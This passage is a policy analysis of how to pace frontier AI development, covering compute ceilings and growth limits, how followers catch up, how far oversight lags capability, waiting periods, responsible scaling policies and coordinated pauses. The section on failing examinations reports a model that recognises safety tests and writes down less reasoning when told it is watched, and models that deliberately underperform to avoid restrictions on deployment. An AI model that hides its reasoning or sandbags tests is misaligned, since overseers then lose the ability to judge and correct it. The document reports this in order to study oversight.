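Under a fixed ceiling at the leader's level, r is zero, so the follower catches up in 1/0.7 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. If the limit starts at the leader's level and rises by 0.2 OOM a year for everyone, the follower catches up in 1/(0.7 − 0.2) = 2 years. But if each developer may grow by 0.2 OOM a year from its own base, the follower is limited to the same growth rate as the leader, and the tenfold gap never closes.

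| Rule | Gap after one year | Time until the follower draws level | Level at which they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10-fold | Never | None |
| Ceiling at 10^27 FLOP | 2-fold | 17 months | 10^27 FLOP |
| Common path rising 0.2 OOM a year | 3.2-fold | 2 years | 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
| 0.2 OOM a year from each developer's own base | 10-fold | Never | None |

Under the own-base limit, the follower falls further behind in time. It needs five years instead of 17 months to reach 10^27 FLOP, so its lag gradually grows from 17 months to five years.

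These results assume that the follower can sustain growth of 0.7 OOM a year. A company short of chips that grows by only 0.4 OOM a year would need two and a half years to reach the ceiling and five years to reach the common path. If it grew by 0.2 OOM a year or less, it would never reach the path.

### More developers at the edge

Other developers would soon join the follower at a common limit. A third developer starting at 10^25 FLOP would reach the ceiling in just under three years and the rising path in four. If chips keep improving at the current pace, the cost of reaching the ceiling would also fall by about four-fifths in four years.

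If a ceiling let followers catch up with the leader, inspectors would have more companies to watch, and more of them would be able to exceed the ceiling. Safety delays would also become harder for the leader. A company that is six months ahead can delay a model to fix a safety problem and still be first. If five others had caught up, the same delay would lose it customers. But no company at the ceiling could get far ahead by training a larger model, which removes one reason to hurry. If the ceiling covers only training compute, though, companies could still compete on algorithms.

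### Protection for incumbents

Measuring growth from each company's own starting level helps with measurement error, but it also builds the companies' initial ranking into the rule. A start-up whose largest run took 10^23 FLOP would need 20 years to reach 10^27 at 0.2 OOM a year, and a company that had never trained a model would have no base to grow from.

An exemption for smaller developers would soften this. If the own-base limit applies only above 10^27 FLOP, the follower grows freely for 17 months, by which time the leader has reached about 1.9 × 10^27. From then on both grow at 0.2 OOM a year, so the gap in compute stays at about twofold and the lag stays at 17 months instead of stretching to five years.

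None of the 2026 proposals described earlier sets a growth rate from each company's own base, but some would have similar effects. If every company may use 15 percent of its compute for capabilities research, a company with ten times as many chips can use ten times as much. Calero's cap on each company's total research compute works more like a ceiling, because it restricts the companies that use the most first and lets others catch up. The 14-day wait that Anthropic adopted applies to models that advance the frontier. If a law used the same test, a follower that only matched existing models might not have to wait.

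### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, made this charge against Amodei's September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but thought Amodei put his commercial ambitions first, since Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He argued that Amodei's proposals all benefited Anthropic, which wanted the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already did.

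Karpf also expected the industry to capture its evaluators. If the evaluators earned industry salaries, the money would come from Anthropic's own funders. If they earned a fifth as much as the employees beside them, they would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He pointed out that banks accept resident supervisors only because the government requires them.

After the November sequel, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected that rules aimed only at companies with large legal teams would let incumbents write the rules and keep newcomers out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports his complaint that Amodei had not explained who would keep the regulator honest. Rules that cover only frontier companies spare a start-up at first, but it would face their full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

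Amodei acknowledged in September that people accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. In the same essay, he said that coordinated pacing would give developers more time without sacrificing their commercial advantage. That does little to reassure anyone who suspects the purpose is to protect that advantage. In November, he answered the accusation more directly, saying that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. He also conceded that a company that stays in front to set a good example speeds up the whole field.

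Some details of his November outline also count against the charge. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone, that states should be free to go beyond federal law in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Incumbents seeking protection would probably ask for the opposite on the last two points.

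It is harder to check what Anthropic has given up. Tech Trenches quotes an October post in which Amodei said that holding back the Mythos model from February to June had probably lost the company much of a several-month lead. The newsletter objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the training run it has now postponed. It still believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company told investors about the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

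The choice of measure affects how easily a government could favour one company. The AI Futures Project argues that compute limits apply equally to all frontier companies, so officials could not use them to punish a company they disliked. A company might still bribe an official to overlook a breach, but that would be easier to catch than a biased risk assessment, which depends on judgement.

### How far behind are the followers?

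Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He also described those companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so their leads over each other are about as long as the 60 to 90 day wait he wants the law to require. A company that waited alone could lose its whole lead in one or two model generations. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gives this as the reason no company will slow down unless the others do.

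Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones by a similar margin. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, since January 2026. An earlier edition of the comparison gave three months and 7 points. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, five months after Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. The confidence interval for K2.6, 148 to 159, is wider than the average gap, so the lag of any single model is uncertain.

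The lag may also be longer than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compared public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Estimates for China overlap with these, since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI puts China's average lag behind the United States at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. It dates models by their public release, and ChinaTalk would add about two months because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests. Moonshot claims that its newer Kimi K3 matches the best American models, but a joint US and British assessment puts it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, according to CFR's *The latest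 in U.S.-China AI competition*.

The AI Futures Project puts China's lag at 4 to 8 months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was where the follower is now) from a forward-looking gap (how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level). The first estimate is backward-looking and the second is forward-looking, and they would be equal only if the follower moved as fast as the leader did. Together they imply that China would catch up at between a third and two-thirds of the American pace.

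### What a limit on the follower's compute misses

The worked example assumes that a follower's progress depends only on its training compute. In practice, followers also learn from the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a company with a tenth of the leader's compute, the same gap as in the example, can make up the difference. It emphasizes that a shortcut narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller company more, so if both companies become twice as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

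Distillation is the shortcut that favours followers most. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had found three Chinese companies using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges, which it judged to be distillation attempts. According to ChinaTalk, Alibaba followed in September with a campaign of 151 million exchanges aimed at software engineering. American companies say this breaks their terms of service. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) replies that the industry widely accepts the technique and that the American crackdown is political. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, agrees that distillation has many legitimate uses, such as making smaller versions of a company's own models.

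An Epoch AI writer guesses, from evidence he calls patchy, that distillation can save several times the compute but probably not ten times. If it were worth a fourfold increase in compute in the example, the leader would have only 2.5 times the follower's effective compute. The follower would catch up in about 7 months under the fixed ceiling and 10 months under the common path. Under the own-base limit, the permanent gap would be 2.5-fold instead of tenfold.

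Distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking. Smaller models retain less of what they copy. DeepSeek's R1 solved 80 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition, but a distilled version with about a twenty-fifth as many active parameters solved 29 percent. An Epoch AI article also predicts that followers will need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to develop strong reasoning. Leaders can also keep their best models from the public.

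A country that steals a model's weights (its trained parameters) gains all of the model's capabilities without using any training compute, so counting its training runs would not reveal the gain. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from secure against a determined state. If these companies race ahead, China could therefore get each new capability soon after they do, and slowing down while improving security might leave them with a larger lead. Lotz reports that protecting the weights of Anthropic's next model was one of the main reasons for its six-week delay.

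Followers can also use published methods or work out unpublished ones. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. According to an Epoch AI article, such copying probably doesn't close much of a tenfold gap, because leaders read followers' papers too.

### Does slowing the leader slow the followers?

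If followers depend on the leader, a rule that holds back the leader will also hold them back. ChinaTalk calls this dependence "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider. It includes distilling the leader's models and buying training data that becomes much cheaper a few months after the leader first buys it. The AI Futures Project makes the same argument for restricting American companies even without a deal, since Chinese companies would then have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

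Suppose the levels in the example stand for effective compute and the follower, with less to copy, slows to half its old speed, or 0.35 OOM a year. It would then need almost three years to reach the fixed ceiling and more than six and a half years to reach the common path.

ChinaTalk relies on an IFP estimate that the leading American companies' 16-fold advantage in compute should give them a lead of about 13 months, about half of which followers recover through distillation. Sixteenfold is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If American companies cut their research compute to a quarter, as Larsen and Dean's 15 percent cap would roughly require, they would lose two doublings, and their lead from compute would fall to about six and a half months. They would keep about three months of that if distillation still recovered half the lead, but nothing if it still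 recovered six and a half months. The first case is probably closer, since a follower has less to learn from a leader that is only slightly ahead.

If companies continue their research but delay each new model's public release by six months, followers must wait six months longer to copy it, and ChinaTalk expects the true gap to persist or even widen. The nine-month rule for research models could instead narrow the gap, because a foreign developer outside the rule could use the leader's newest public model for research months before the leader could.

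The argument from drafting also weakens as companies get better at preventing drafting. ChinaTalk reports that, according to Anthropic's early evidence, distillers have collected 90 to 99 percent less data since the company hid its models' full reasoning and added other defences, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, followers will probably fall further behind, but a slowdown by the leader will slow them less.

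Followers that rely on the leader's advances can still catch up eventually. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain about a year at most by restraining AI alone, after which American companies would have to speed up again to stay ahead. It thinks an international agreement could gain years or decades.

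## Which design keeps oversight in step with capability?

Overseers can only examine models that already exist, and developers keep working in the meantime. Suppose that testing a new model, fixing its safeguards and adapting the rules takes a time τ, and that capability grows at a rate g. By the time the overseers finish, the frontier has moved ahead of the model they examined by

unexamined gain = g × τ

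Suppose overseers need six months to understand a new model. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. At that rate, the newest model uses 2.2 times as much compute (0.35 OOM more) as the last one overseers understand. With a speed limit of 0.2 OOM a year, it uses 26 percent more (0.1 OOM). Under a ceiling, developers stop at the limit, and overseers catch up six months later.

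A rule on training compute does not restrict software, however. The last column of the table adds software progress of 1 OOM a year.

| Rule on training compute | Unexamined gain in training compute | Unexamined gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 OOM (2.2-fold) | 0.85 OOM (7.1-fold) |
| Speed limit of 0.2 OOM a year | 0.10 OOM (1.3-fold) | 0.60 OOM (4.0-fold) |
| Ceiling | None | 0.50 OOM (3.2-fold) |

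A ceiling on effective compute would also cut the last column to zero, but only until somebody lifted it. After the four-year ceiling in the earlier example, a developer's old budget would buy 2.5 OOM more effective compute. If developers used half of that increase in the first six months, the unexamined gain would be 1.25 OOM, or 18-fold, which is more than with no rule.

The examination time τ probably won't stay constant. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026, LessWrong) argues that more capable models have problems that are harder to find in short tests, such as those that appear only when many agents work together or when a model works on a long task. If τ doubles, the unexamined gain also doubles unless the speed limit is halved.

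Without a rule, g changes as well. In November 2026 METR reported that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with research probably explained most of the change. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, but that the company's internal models rule this out. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how long the acceleration might last. If capabilities advance twice as fast, overseers have to finish their work in half the time to keep the gap the same. A speed limit on capability would remove that pressure, but a limit on training compute might not, because much of the extra speed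 comes from better research.

### Equal steps, unequal danger

The model so far treats every order of magnitude as equally important, but what matters is the danger in the unexamined part. If D(x) is the danger at level x, the danger that overseers have not examined is roughly

D(x + gτ) − D(x) ≈ D′(x) × g × τ

where D′(x) is how steeply danger rises at that level. A constant speed limit fixes g and has no effect on D′(x), so it can be needlessly slow in one place and too fast in another.

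Perplexity has the same problem, since small falls in the score have brought very different new abilities.

A regulator who knew at which capability levels danger rose steeply could allocate the same total time better. Suppose capability will rise by 2 orders of magnitude in ten years, and a stretch of 0.5 orders of magnitude in the middle is much more dangerous than the rest.

| | Constant limit of 0.2 OOM a year | Limit that varies |
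|---|---|---|
| Speed outside the dangerous stretch | 0.2 OOM a year | 0.5 OOM a year |
| Time outside it | 7.5 years | 3 years |
| Speed inside it | 0.2 OOM a year | 0.07 OOM a year |
| Time inside it | 2.5 years | 7 years |
| Unexamined gain inside it (six-month examination) | 0.10 OOM | 0.04 OOM |

The varying limit nearly triples the time overseers have in the dangerous stretch, where they need it most. But if the regulator slows developers down 0.5 OOM too late, they cross the whole stretch at 0.5 OOM a year, which takes one year instead of two and a half. The constant limit wastes time, but it doesn't require the regulator to know where the danger is.

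### Slowing inside a critical window

In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero bases his case for varying the speed on what people can usefully do at each level of capability. His critical windows, the levels just before the dangerous ones, differ by risk. For unemployment, the window may open when AI starts to displace workers and politicians become willing to prepare. For AI that pursues the wrong goals, it opens when researchers can experiment on models close to the ones they fear, and when AI can do more of the safety research.

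A ceiling imposed too early holds AI at a level where there is little to learn and stops people from finding out where the window is. Even a well-placed ceiling becomes less useful as researchers run out of things to learn from existing models, and capability then has to rise a little before they can learn more. That is one reason Calero wants adjustable caps. He thinks slowing and stopping can be combined, and the best policy may be to slow down on the way into a window, stop there for a while and then let capability grow slowly again. IFP's version of pacing is also conditional, with resources moving to spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer if automated research passes a threshold for severe risk.

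Staying inside a window is also risky, because the longer developers keep a nearly dangerous model, the more chances there are for someone to steal it or for the capability to spread to less careful developers. Calero thinks staying there without doing useful work could be worse than moving on. A real window has no clear boundaries, and people may not know they are in one.

He thinks a complete stop could still be right in four cases:

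- Harm jumps suddenly at some level of capability.
- Preparation is almost as useful far from the danger as close to it.
- No reliable warning signs show where the dangerous capabilities begin.
- The preparation takes so long that only a stop provides enough time.

The unexamined gain helps explain the first and third cases. If a dangerous ability appears without warning and examiners need time τ to find it, the frontier may be gτ beyond it by the time they do. A speed limit of 0.2 OOM a year keeps that overshoot to 0.1 OOM, which may be tolerable if harm grows gradually. If one model above the line could cause a catastrophe, any overshoot is too much, and developers have to stop below the line. But the third case is in tension with Calero's main argument. He opposes early pauses partly because nobody can tell when a window will open, yet the same ignorance makes it risky to keep moving slowly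 towards it.

### Where a compute cap buys its time

The AI Futures Project has modelled where the extra time from several rules would fall. Its August simulation starts when a company reaches "Automated Coder", the point at which it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI. From then on, the company follows the compute shares proposed in August, which leave an effective research share of 10 percent. The forecasters ran the simulation with the median assumptions of two team members.

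Most of the time gained by the cap on research compute came at relatively low levels of capability, which the forecasters call the opposite of what they want. Late in an intelligence explosion, going too fast is more dangerous, and time is more valuable because more capable AI can help with safety and governance. The forecasters expect their nine-month rule for research models to do better, allowing faster progress than the cap at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones.

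Suppose, for example, that three successive generations of models would take 12, 4 and 1 months to develop without a rule. A cap that makes all research three times slower would lengthen those times to 36, 12 and 3 months, while a nine-month wait would add at most nine months to each.

| Generation | No rule | Research three times slower | Nine-month wait, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 36 months | 21 months |
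| Second | 4 months | 12 months | 13 months |
| Third | 1 month | 3 months | 10 months |

The cap adds 34 months of delay, but 24 of them come before the first generation is finished. The wait adds up to 27 months, spread evenly, so it slows the last and fastest step much more. The real delay from a wait would be shorter because researchers would keep working with an older model.

Larsen and Dean expect a year's delay from their 15 percent cap, which is long enough for two consecutive six-month examinations. They published quickly because they thought the situation was urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any single detail. If the August finding also holds for their cap, much of that year would come before the most dangerous stage.

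In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, LessWrong, 2026), Lifland and Dean judged compute caps to be about as good as delays on deploying research models, or slightly better, though they said they might well change their minds. Ignoring politics, they would combine the two, because a cap works immediately and a delay has more effect later. They also consider a "freeze", which would bar any model above a fixed level of capability from doing AI research. A freeze puts a ceiling on the research tools, but the models that companies build with them can still improve.

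The forecasters are confident that strong restraint makes sense from roughly the Automated Coder milestone, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030, but they disagree about starting sooner. Some think strong restraint today would clearly help, and others think its effect would be neutral or weakly good. Starting earlier would mostly delay the milestone and would add less time to the dangerous period after it. All the forecasters want a moderate version now, so that governments and companies learn how to do it. Waiting is risky because a company may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees it has reached this one.

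### What the simulations take for granted

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, describes two important assumptions in the project's model. Compute grows at a fixed rate of about 180 percent a year, whatever happens to AI progress. And AI's "research taste", its judgement about which experiments to run and what the results mean, improves by three standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace.

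Bodkin doubts that all kinds of judgement will improve so quickly. AI can practise predicting whether a small experiment's result will hold at a larger scale, because the larger experiment provides the answer. Learning whether a better score means a more useful model is harder, because people have to watch for gaming and try the model on real work. He built a version in which this second skill improves by only half a standard deviation a year, and it predicts AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all intellectual work in February 2029. With the faster rate for both skills, the date is June 2027. Changing this one uncertain assumption moves the date by 20 months, more than the delay Larsen and Dean expect from their cap.

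The simulated results also depend on companies obeying the rule and on the rule covering the right work. They are medians of wide distributions, so they are better for comparing rules than for predicting dates.

Other models give compute a larger role. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that the length of task AI can complete grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one rate halves the other. The paper tests part of this theory on two families of open models, Llama and Qwen, and finds a roughly linear relationship between log training compute and log time horizon. Using OpenAI's projections of its compute, the model predicts that AI able to complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time will arrive seven years later than it would if the trend continued. If this model is right, a slowdown in compute would help overseers far more than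 the AI Futures Project expects. But it draws on data from 2019 to 2025, before AI did much of the research, and the feedback from AI doing research drives the explosion in the project's model.

### Signs that examination is already failing

All of this assumes that an examination of length τ ends with an answer, but the case of GPT-6 Astra suggests that it may not. Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that safety testers found that about half the time, the model could tell it was being tested. When they told Astra that someone was reading its chain of thought, it wrote down much less of its reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway.

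Rodriguez notes that researchers have caught other models doing badly on purpose after the models worked out that a high score would keep them from being deployed. Her account is a summary for a general audience, and recognising a test does not prove that a model behaved differently because of it. But good behaviour in a test that the model recognises is still weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

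In the simple model, this makes τ longer. If examiners can rely only on tests that Astra does not recognise, they need about twice as many for the same amount of evidence. A six-month examination then takes twelve months, and at 0.2 OOM a year the unexamined gain doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 OOM. If a later model recognised every test, τ would have no upper limit, and oversight would fall behind at any speed above zero until researchers found a different way to check.

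Extra time alone doesn't fix this. OpenAI had paused its largest training run for a few weeks to improve security and run more tests, but the testers were still uncertain. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have not given outside evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, because the companies want to protect their trade secrets.

### Is 14, 60 or 90 days long enough?

In the unexamined-gain model, if the waiting period W is at least as long as the examination period τ, researchers never use an AI model that overseers have not finished checking. If W is shorter, they use the AI model for a time τ − W before the results are in. With a six-month examination, a 60-day wait leaves four months of such use, and a 14-day wait leaves about five and a half.

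Critics have mostly asked how far the waits would delay dangerous AI. The day after Amodei published his proposal, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gave estimates from the AI Futures Project's model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
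|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90 days | About 2 months | About 5 months | Not given |

Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hoped for, because researchers would meanwhile use a model only slightly behind the delayed one. Lifland's estimates are generous to the proposals, since they assume that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei's rule would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities. In the model behind these estimates, postponing the start of pretraining by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low.

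These figures measure delay, but a waiting period can help overseers without causing much delay. Under Wang's version, a company would give an auditor a fingerprint of a new model's exact parameters, then wait a fixed number of days before using the model internally for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90 as problems became harder to find. The company could keep training its next model, because blocking that training would build up an overhang and give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. But an untested model could still be stolen during the wait, a weakness that Rodriguez sees in any rule that applies only once a dangerous model exists.

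Amodei defends the wait by arguing that even a short one keeps a new model from starting work on its successor at once, but he still rejects a pause. Some evidence suggests that companies can use extra time. The Straits Times reports that during the pretraining delay Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, although the number doesn't show how serious they were. Lifland welcomes the 14-day experiment as practice and calls its effect "non-negligible", but wants longer waits.

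The larger disagreement is about how much work remains. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States sought an international agreement. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better, according to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz has seen no plan likely to make superintelligence go well if developers build it in 2027. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and he relies much less on international agreement.

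Amodei's proposal does let a qualified agency extend the wait substantially. If the agency based the wait on how long its tests took, the six-month examination used here would require about 180 days, twice the top of his initial range. If the work doubled because models recognised the tests, the wait would be a full year, longer than the nine months the AI Futures Project suggested in August.

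## Should a ceiling rise on a schedule or on evidence?

Unless lawmakers want a ceiling to be permanent, they need a rule for raising it. They could fix the dates in advance, or let the ceiling rise only when developers produce certain evidence, such as a working method for monitoring stronger models. They could also fix the dates but let a regulator block a rise. The choice matters most when nobody makes a decision, which can happen because regulators are often slow, divided or short of information.

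| | Dated schedule | Evidence | Schedule with an override |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody decides | The ceiling rises | The ceiling stays | The ceiling rises |
| Who has to make the case | Opponents of the rise, who must get the law changed | The developer, who must show that the rise is safe | The regulator, who must show that it is not |
| Most likely error | Rising too early | Never rising | Rising too early because the regulator was slow |

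The 0.2 OOM target is a dated schedule, while OpenAI's common limits would rise on evidence. Amodei's waiting period is a schedule with an override, since researchers may use the new model after 60 to 90 days unless an agency extends the wait. Anthropic's own measures in November 2026 use two of these designs, and in both the company judges its own progress. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic will start pretraining its next model in January unless it is dissatisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Anthropic's pause on general releases of new frontier models will last until the company gets better at flagging misuse.

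Suppose the next rise is safe only once researchers have a new monitoring method. They have a 40 percent chance of finishing it within a year, a 35 percent chance of finishing later and a 25 percent chance of never finishing. A schedule that raises the ceiling after a year therefore has a 60 percent chance of raising it too early. An evidence rule avoids that error if whoever judges the evidence makes no mistakes, but it has a 25 percent chance of never raising the ceiling. If a regulator can override the schedule and does so in time in four out of five cases where it is needed, the chance of an early rise falls to 12 percent.

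Repeated applications make a wrong approval more likely. If an assessor wrongly approves an unsafe step 5 percent of the time and a developer may apply ten times, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent, assuming the errors are independent. A rule that raises the ceiling on evidence therefore has to limit retries or take earlier failures into account.

### The case for dates and the case for evidence

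A schedule lets companies and overseers plan ahead. A developer knows how large a model it may train three years from now, which helps when a data centre takes two years to build, and testers know their deadline. A schedule also gives lobbyists fewer opportunities, because the main dispute happens once, when lawmakers write it. Under an evidence rule, companies have a reason to lobby whoever judges the evidence each time the ceiling might rise.

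But politicians can rewrite a schedule too. In 1980 Britain published falling targets for money supply growth several years ahead. A year later, after the money supply had grown faster than planned, the chancellor reset the base from which growth was measured. A schedule also doesn't reflect what people discover along the way. OpenAI could not foresee what models would be able to do at each perplexity score, so any dates it had chosen would have been guesses about danger as well as progress.

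In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero suggests two ways to combine a schedule with evidence, both meant for a central body that decides more slowly than AI improves. Officials could forecast progress and set a schedule in advance, so that restrictions tighten or loosen unless someone overrides them. They could also build automatic circuit-breakers, which impose a restriction when a measurement crosses a threshold. To detect runaway AI research, he would watch signs such as how much AI raises researchers' productivity, the share of compute that goes to AI systems doing research inside the company, and the growth of capability scores.

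A circuit-breaker trips automatically, without anyone having to decide at the time, but measurement error can trip it as easily as real danger. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the confidence interval for a single model can span 11 points, which is most of a year's rise, so a breaker that compared two models released a few months apart would often trip because of measurement error alone.

### Tests at every fourfold increase

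Developers have applied evidence-based rules to themselves since September 2023, when Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into AI safety levels, an idea borrowed from the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Each higher level required stricter security and safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause scaling whenever its models were about to outgrow its safeguards.

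To notice in time, the company would test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute doubled, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. Effective compute now grows by about 1.7 OOM a year, so it doubles in about two months, quadruples in just over four and grows sixfold in about five and a half.

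Anthropic wanted its tests to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from danger. The next round of tests came after a fourfold increase, so training could continue during testing. Suppose a 100-day run uses compute at a constant rate and ends at six times the effective compute of the last model tested. It reaches the fourfold mark on day 67, which leaves testers 33 days before the run uses up the sixfold margin.

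If a model set off the warning and the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue. Otherwise it would stop training and investigate, with three possible results:

- If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would write a new one, update the policy and resume.
- If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
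- If the model had already passed the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would consider deleting them.

The first result is the weak point, because the company that failed a test could decide that the test was wrong. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of the company's own governance.

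The first year exposed practical problems. Anthropic (2026) records in its revision log that it finished one round of tests three days late because staff were still working out how to draw out the model's full abilities. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushing them. It also admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence, so it relied on rough predictions and judged the risk minimal while capabilities were improving smoothly. At today's pace, effective compute grows about sevenfold in six months, so six months between tests would now be enough to use up the original buffer.

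### Why Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause

As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* cites a collective action problem. Total risk depends on what every developer does, so if a careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful company could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following"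 alone. Anthropic promises to act in line with the recommendations when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

Before the rewrite, if safeguards were late, training stopped unless the board changed the policy. Now, if competitors aren't holding to the same standard, training continues unless Anthropic chooses to stop. Anthropic clarified in April that it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, and its six-week delay in November shows that it sometimes does. But because pausing is now optional in that case, outsiders can't hold Anthropic to it as they could to a promise.

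Anthropic has replaced the old levels with published safety goals and Risk Reports. It grades itself against the goals, and in the reports it weighs the risks of its models against their benefits. The reports come out every three to six months, according to the news article *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*.

### Pausing together

If one company can't afford to stop alone, the obvious answer is for all of them to stop together. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme in which one company's failed test would stop them all:

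1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and puts safeguards in place, ideally under the eye of a third party.
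5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold.

The safety threshold could be higher than the danger threshold that triggered the pause, with harder and more varied tests. This would keep developers from resuming on a marginal result, but it would also make a long pause more likely. The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who decides.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who checks that developers pause | Who lets work resume |
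|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Developers or a third party | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | An auditor | The other developers | The developers together |
| One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett thought a shared auditor struck the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept, and they wanted a legal requirement eventually. Their main legal worry was antitrust. Competitors who agree among themselves to stop work may break antitrust law in the United States and the European Union, and American courts may not accept public safety as a defence. An auditor that passes on news of a failure might ease this worry.

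They also did not settle which models count as "similar", which determines how much of the industry one failed test would stop. They saw that companies could abuse the scheme. A leader might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and if each company had its own auditor, a company that was behind might want a pause to catch up. They hoped that transparent tests and protected whistleblowers would deter this. Algorithms could also improve during a pause and add to the overhang, so the pause would have to slow research too.

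### A limit of 1 percent a month

The last and most ambitious of the AI Futures Project's August options would limit risk directly. Several outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe. The government would take a weighted average of the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company to stay below a threshold, such as 1 percent a month. A company could make its models more capable as fast as it liked, provided it persuaded the assessors that the risk stayed low.

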